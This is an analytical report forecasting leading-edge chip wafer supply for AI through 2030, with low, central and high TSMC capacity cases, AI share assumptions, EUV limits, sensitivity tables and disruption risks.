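SEMI, the trade association of chipmakers and their suppliers, publishes widely used forecasts of fab capacity. Its forecasts for all 300 mm fabs have changed little. SEMI (2022) expected capacity of 9.2 million wafers per month in 2025, and SEMI (2023) expected 9.6 million in 2026. SEMI's June 2025 outlook implies about 9.1 million and 9.7 million for those years. Because these later figures are also SEMI's estimates, the comparison only partly tests the accuracy of the earlier forecasts.

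SEMI's forecasts for the newest nodes look less accurate. SEMI (2024) expected leading-edge capacity to grow by 17% in 2025, and in January 2025 SEMI (2025) forecast 16% for 7 nm and below. Epoch AI estimates that world output of N3 and N5 wafers rose by 53% that year. Part of the difference arose because TSMC was filling lines that had been partly idle in early 2024.

SEMI also starts from a much larger base. In June 2025, SEMI (2025) put capacity at 7 nm and below at 982,000 wafers per month, while the world was making about 360,000 leading-edge wafers per month at the end of that year. Applying SEMI's percentages to the smaller number would therefore understate growth, so the number of wafers added is a better guide. SEMI expected capacity at 7 nm and below to grow by 240,000 wafers per month, from 1.16 million in 2026 to 1.4 million in 2028.

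That outlook may now be too low, because chipmakers have raised their spending. In April 2026, SEMI forecast that spending on 300 mm fab equipment would reach $172 billion in 2029. By October it had raised that to $227 billion, according to Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026). Some of the extra money will go to memory or pay for more expensive machines. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) projects a 6% fall in spending in 2030, which would mostly affect supply after that year.

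### Three cases for total supply

The estimate adds TSMC's combined N3 and N5 capacity, its N2 and later nodes, and its rivals' output.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 and N5 at the end of 2026, wafers per month | 380,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Four new N3 fabs due in 2027 and 2028 | A year late, with smaller fabs abroad | On time | On time, plus 20,000 per month from faster machines |
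| N2 and later at the end of 2026 | 90,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| N2 and later at the end of 2028 | 200,000 | 240,000 | 290,000 |
| N2 and later at the end of 2030 | 300,000 | 490,000 | 600,000 |
| Rivals' average monthly output in 2029 | 46,000 | 70,000 | 95,000 |
| EUV machines | Enough | Just enough | Enough only if they run faster |

Each new N3 fab makes 30,000 wafers per month at full output. It reaches a third of that by the end of its first year and all of it a year later. In the low case, the Arizona and Japanese fabs each make 15,000 wafers per month at full output, the capacity SemiMedia reported in 2024.

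A one-year delay is realistic. In May 2024, TSMC planned to start its second Japanese fab in 2027 and its second Arizona fab in 2028. It has since delayed the Japanese fab to 2028 and moved the Arizona fab up to 2027. The Japanese delay may have a special cause, because Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC switched the fab from a 7 nm-class process to N3.

The high case for N2 starts with 100,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026 and applies TSMC's target of 70% annual growth, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC sees 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* (2026), to reach about 290,000 at the end of 2028. The result would be much lower if TSMC meant yearly output instead of year-end capacity, so the central case uses 240,000. The low case uses 200,000 by 2028, a July 2025 forecast from Chen and Chen's *TSMC sees 2nm orders surge*.

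In the central case, these assumptions give TSMC 500,000 leading-edge wafers per month at the end of 2026, 580,000 at the end of 2027, 720,000 at the end of 2028, 870,000 at the end of 2029 and 1.01 million at the end of 2030. The low case reaches 770,000 by the end of 2030, and the high case reaches 1.14 million.

Yearly output is 12 times the average of the monthly rates at the start and end of the year, plus the rivals' output.

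| World leading-edge wafers | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.2 million | 5.3 million | 5.3 million |
| 2027 | 6.4 million | 7.0 million | 7.2 million |
| 2028 | 7.2 million | 8.4 million | 9.2 million |
| 2029 | 8.3 million | 10.4 million | 11.7 million |
| 2030 | 9.4 million | 12.3 million | 14.2 million |
| Average growth from 2025 | 20% a year | 26% a year | 30% a year |

The totals count wafers started. Counting finished wafers would lower each of them by about 5%.

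The central growth rate is close to TSMC's growth rate since 2020, but 25% growth from a much larger base requires far more construction. TSMC has sped up construction accordingly. Tom's Hardware reports nine new fab phases a year in 2025 and 2026, compared with the five a year TrendForce gives for 2022 and 2023. Both counts appear to include packaging plants.

TSMC's spending also supports the central case. If production follows spending by two years, the company's capex for 2025 to 2027 would pay for 340,000 to 410,000 wafers per month of new capacity by the end of 2029, and the central case adds 370,000.

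### How AI supply can outgrow total supply

AI's wafer supply grows as follows:

**AI growth factor = total growth factor × (AI's new share ÷ AI's old share)**

AI used about 13% of leading-edge wafers in 2025 and 26% in 2026, including wafers for CPUs and network chips. The next table uses an assumed AI share that rises to 35% in 2027 and 52% in 2030.

| Central case | Total wafers | Growth | AI share | AI wafers | Growth |
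|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.3 million | 39% | 26% | 1.4 million | 170% |
| 2027 | 7.0 million | 30% | 35% | 2.4 million | 75% |
| 2028 | 8.4 million | 21% | 42% | 3.5 million | 45% |
| 2029 | 10.4 million | 24% | 48% | 5.0 million | 41% |
| 2030 | 12.3 million | 18% | 52% | 6.4 million | 28% |

In 2026, AI's wafer supply grew more from the doubling of its share than from growth in total output. By 2030, most of the boost from a rising share is gone, and if the share then stayed at 52%, AI's supply would grow only as fast as total output.

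Computing power can grow faster than wafer supply because newer chips do more work per wafer. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's shipments of TPU computing power doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

The 35% share for 2027 is consistent with the extra wafers that existing fabs could provide. Later shares are more speculative because AI chips will be moving to N2, which many other buyers also want. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) reports that by May 2026, TSMC had received about 25 finished N2 designs and had more than 70 others in development. The assumed shares leave other buyers with 5.9 million wafers in 2030, up from 3.9 million in 2026. If other buyers still used only 3.9 million in 2030, AI would get 8.4 million.

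The next table applies the same shares to all three cases and converts the central case using 61,000 wafers and about 365,000 Rubin-sized accelerators per gigawatt.

| AI wafers | Low | Central | High | Central case in gigawatts | Central case in accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.2 million | 2.4 million | 2.5 million | 40 | 15 million |
| 2028 | 3.0 million | 3.5 million | 3.9 million | 58 | 21 million |
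| 2029 | 4.0 million | 5.0 million | 5.6 million | 82 | 30 million |
| 2030 | 4.9 million | 6.4 million | 7.4 million | 105 | 38 million |

The range for 2030 is 80 to 121 gigawatts. If each Rubin uses the low estimate of silicon, the same wafers would be enough for about twice as many gigawatts, though there might not be enough power, memory and packaging to match.

EUV lithography machines would be fully used by 2030. In the central case, AI logic and memory need about 370 machines that year and other logic chips need about 200. If ordinary memory and research take another 130, roughly what they used in 2025, the total is 700, which is about the average number in use in 2030. The high case needs about 785, so it works only if machines run about 12% faster than Patel assumes.

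### When the gap could close

The demand projection of 2 to 3 million wafers for 2028 assumes growth of 25 to 50% a year from the 1.4 million that AI uses in 2026. Supply would then catch up in 2027, which is hard to believe because TSMC expected an even tighter market that year than in 2026. The starting point is probably too low, since AI companies wanted more than the 1.4 million wafers they could get.

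The next table therefore also includes an illustrative case in which 2026 demand is 2.1 million wafers, 50% more than AI companies received.

| Demand in 2026 and yearly growth | Low supply | Central supply | High supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 million, 25% | Closes in 2027 | Closes in 2027 | Closes in 2027 |
| 1.4 million, 50% | Closes in 2027, reopens in 2028 | Closes in 2027, reopens in 2030 | Closes in 2027 |
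| 2.1 million, 25% | Still open in 2030 | Closes in 2028 | Closes in 2028 |
| 2.1 million, 50% | Still open in 2030 | Still open in 2030 | Still open in 2030 |

Several of these results depend on margins of 5 to 10%, so small errors could move the dates by a year. The third row best fits the evidence on timing. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for the next two years, which suggests the gap will last into 2028. But if demand grows much faster than 25% a year from that higher starting point, supply does not catch up before 2031 in any of the cases.

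### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the central case, which gives AI 6.4 million wafers in 2030.

| Change | AI wafers in 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI's share is 40% or 65% instead of 52% | 4.9 million or 8.0 million |
| N2 and later nodes follow the low or high case | 5.5 million or 7.0 million |
| Everything TSMC adds after 2026 arrives a year late | 5.5 million |
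| ASML makes 85 EUV machines a year from 2028 instead of 110 | 5.8 million |
| Rivals' output follows the low or high case | 6.2 million or 6.6 million |
| Only the four new N3 fabs are a year late | 6.3 million |
| TSMC converts another 20,000 N5 wafers per month to N3 | About 6.4 million |

AI's share is the most important input, and it is the hardest to forecast because it depends on prices and on what phone and PC makers do. For 2030, the pace of N2 and A14 matters far more than when the N3 fabs start, because those fabs will be at or near full output by then even if they start late.

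Delays reduce supply by a larger percentage in nearer years. If all the capacity TSMC adds after 2026 came a year late, the supply for AI in 2028 would fall from 3.5 to 3.0 million wafers. Conversion hardly affects the total, though it can still help a customer whose chip needs N3.

### Comparison with published forecasts

Most published forecasts cover computing power, electricity or revenue instead of wafers. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s.

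The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a starting point of 15 million H100-equivalents. If it takes nine months to get from wafer start to working server, chips from all of the 2026 wafers and about a quarter of the 2027 wafers could be running by December 2027. If all the N3 wafers became Rubins and all the N5 wafers became Blackwells, the total would be about 73 million H100-equivalents in 16-bit calculations and 123 million in 8-bit. Dean's forecast is within that range. Most of the growth comes from faster chips, so a tenfold increase in computing power doesn't require ten times as many wafers.

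Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year by 2030 would require using every EUV machine for AI chips. It is almost twice the central case, in which nearly half of the leading-edge wafers go to other buyers.

Futurum (2026), a technology research firm, forecasts a $1.2 trillion market for data-center chips in 2030. That would buy 30 million Rubin-sized accelerators at $40,000 each, which would need about 5.1 million wafers. This is slightly above the low case, so fabs are likely to make enough silicon to meet the forecast. The wafer estimate depends heavily on the assumed price, and the market also includes chips that cost much less than a Rubin.

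The Machine Behind AI, an online guide, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI agents' demand for CPUs would widen the 2030 gap in foundry supply from 7% to 15% unless the industry adds capacity. If demand grows by 50% a year from 1.4 million wafers, the gap in the central case would be similar, with 10% of demand unmet. This agreement is weak evidence because the guide is a secondhand source and the bank may define the gap differently.

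### Disruptions outside the range

**A conflict over Taiwan** would reduce supply the most. Even at the end of 2030, only about 170,000 of the 1.01 million wafers per month in the central case for TSMC would come from Arizona and Japan, so a war or blockade could cut off more than 80% of its leading-edge output.

**A major earthquake** could stop several fabs at once and ruin the wafers inside them. TSMC estimated its losses from a January 2025 earthquake in southern Taiwan, where its main N3 and N5 site is located, at about NT$5.3 billion (around $160 million).

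An accident at a sole supplier could delay new capacity everywhere. In January 2022, a fire damaged part of an ASML factory in Berlin that makes components for lithography machines.

**A collapse in AI investment** would reduce supply more slowly. TSMC would cancel or postpone fabs, much as it cut its budget in 2022 when phone and PC sales fell.
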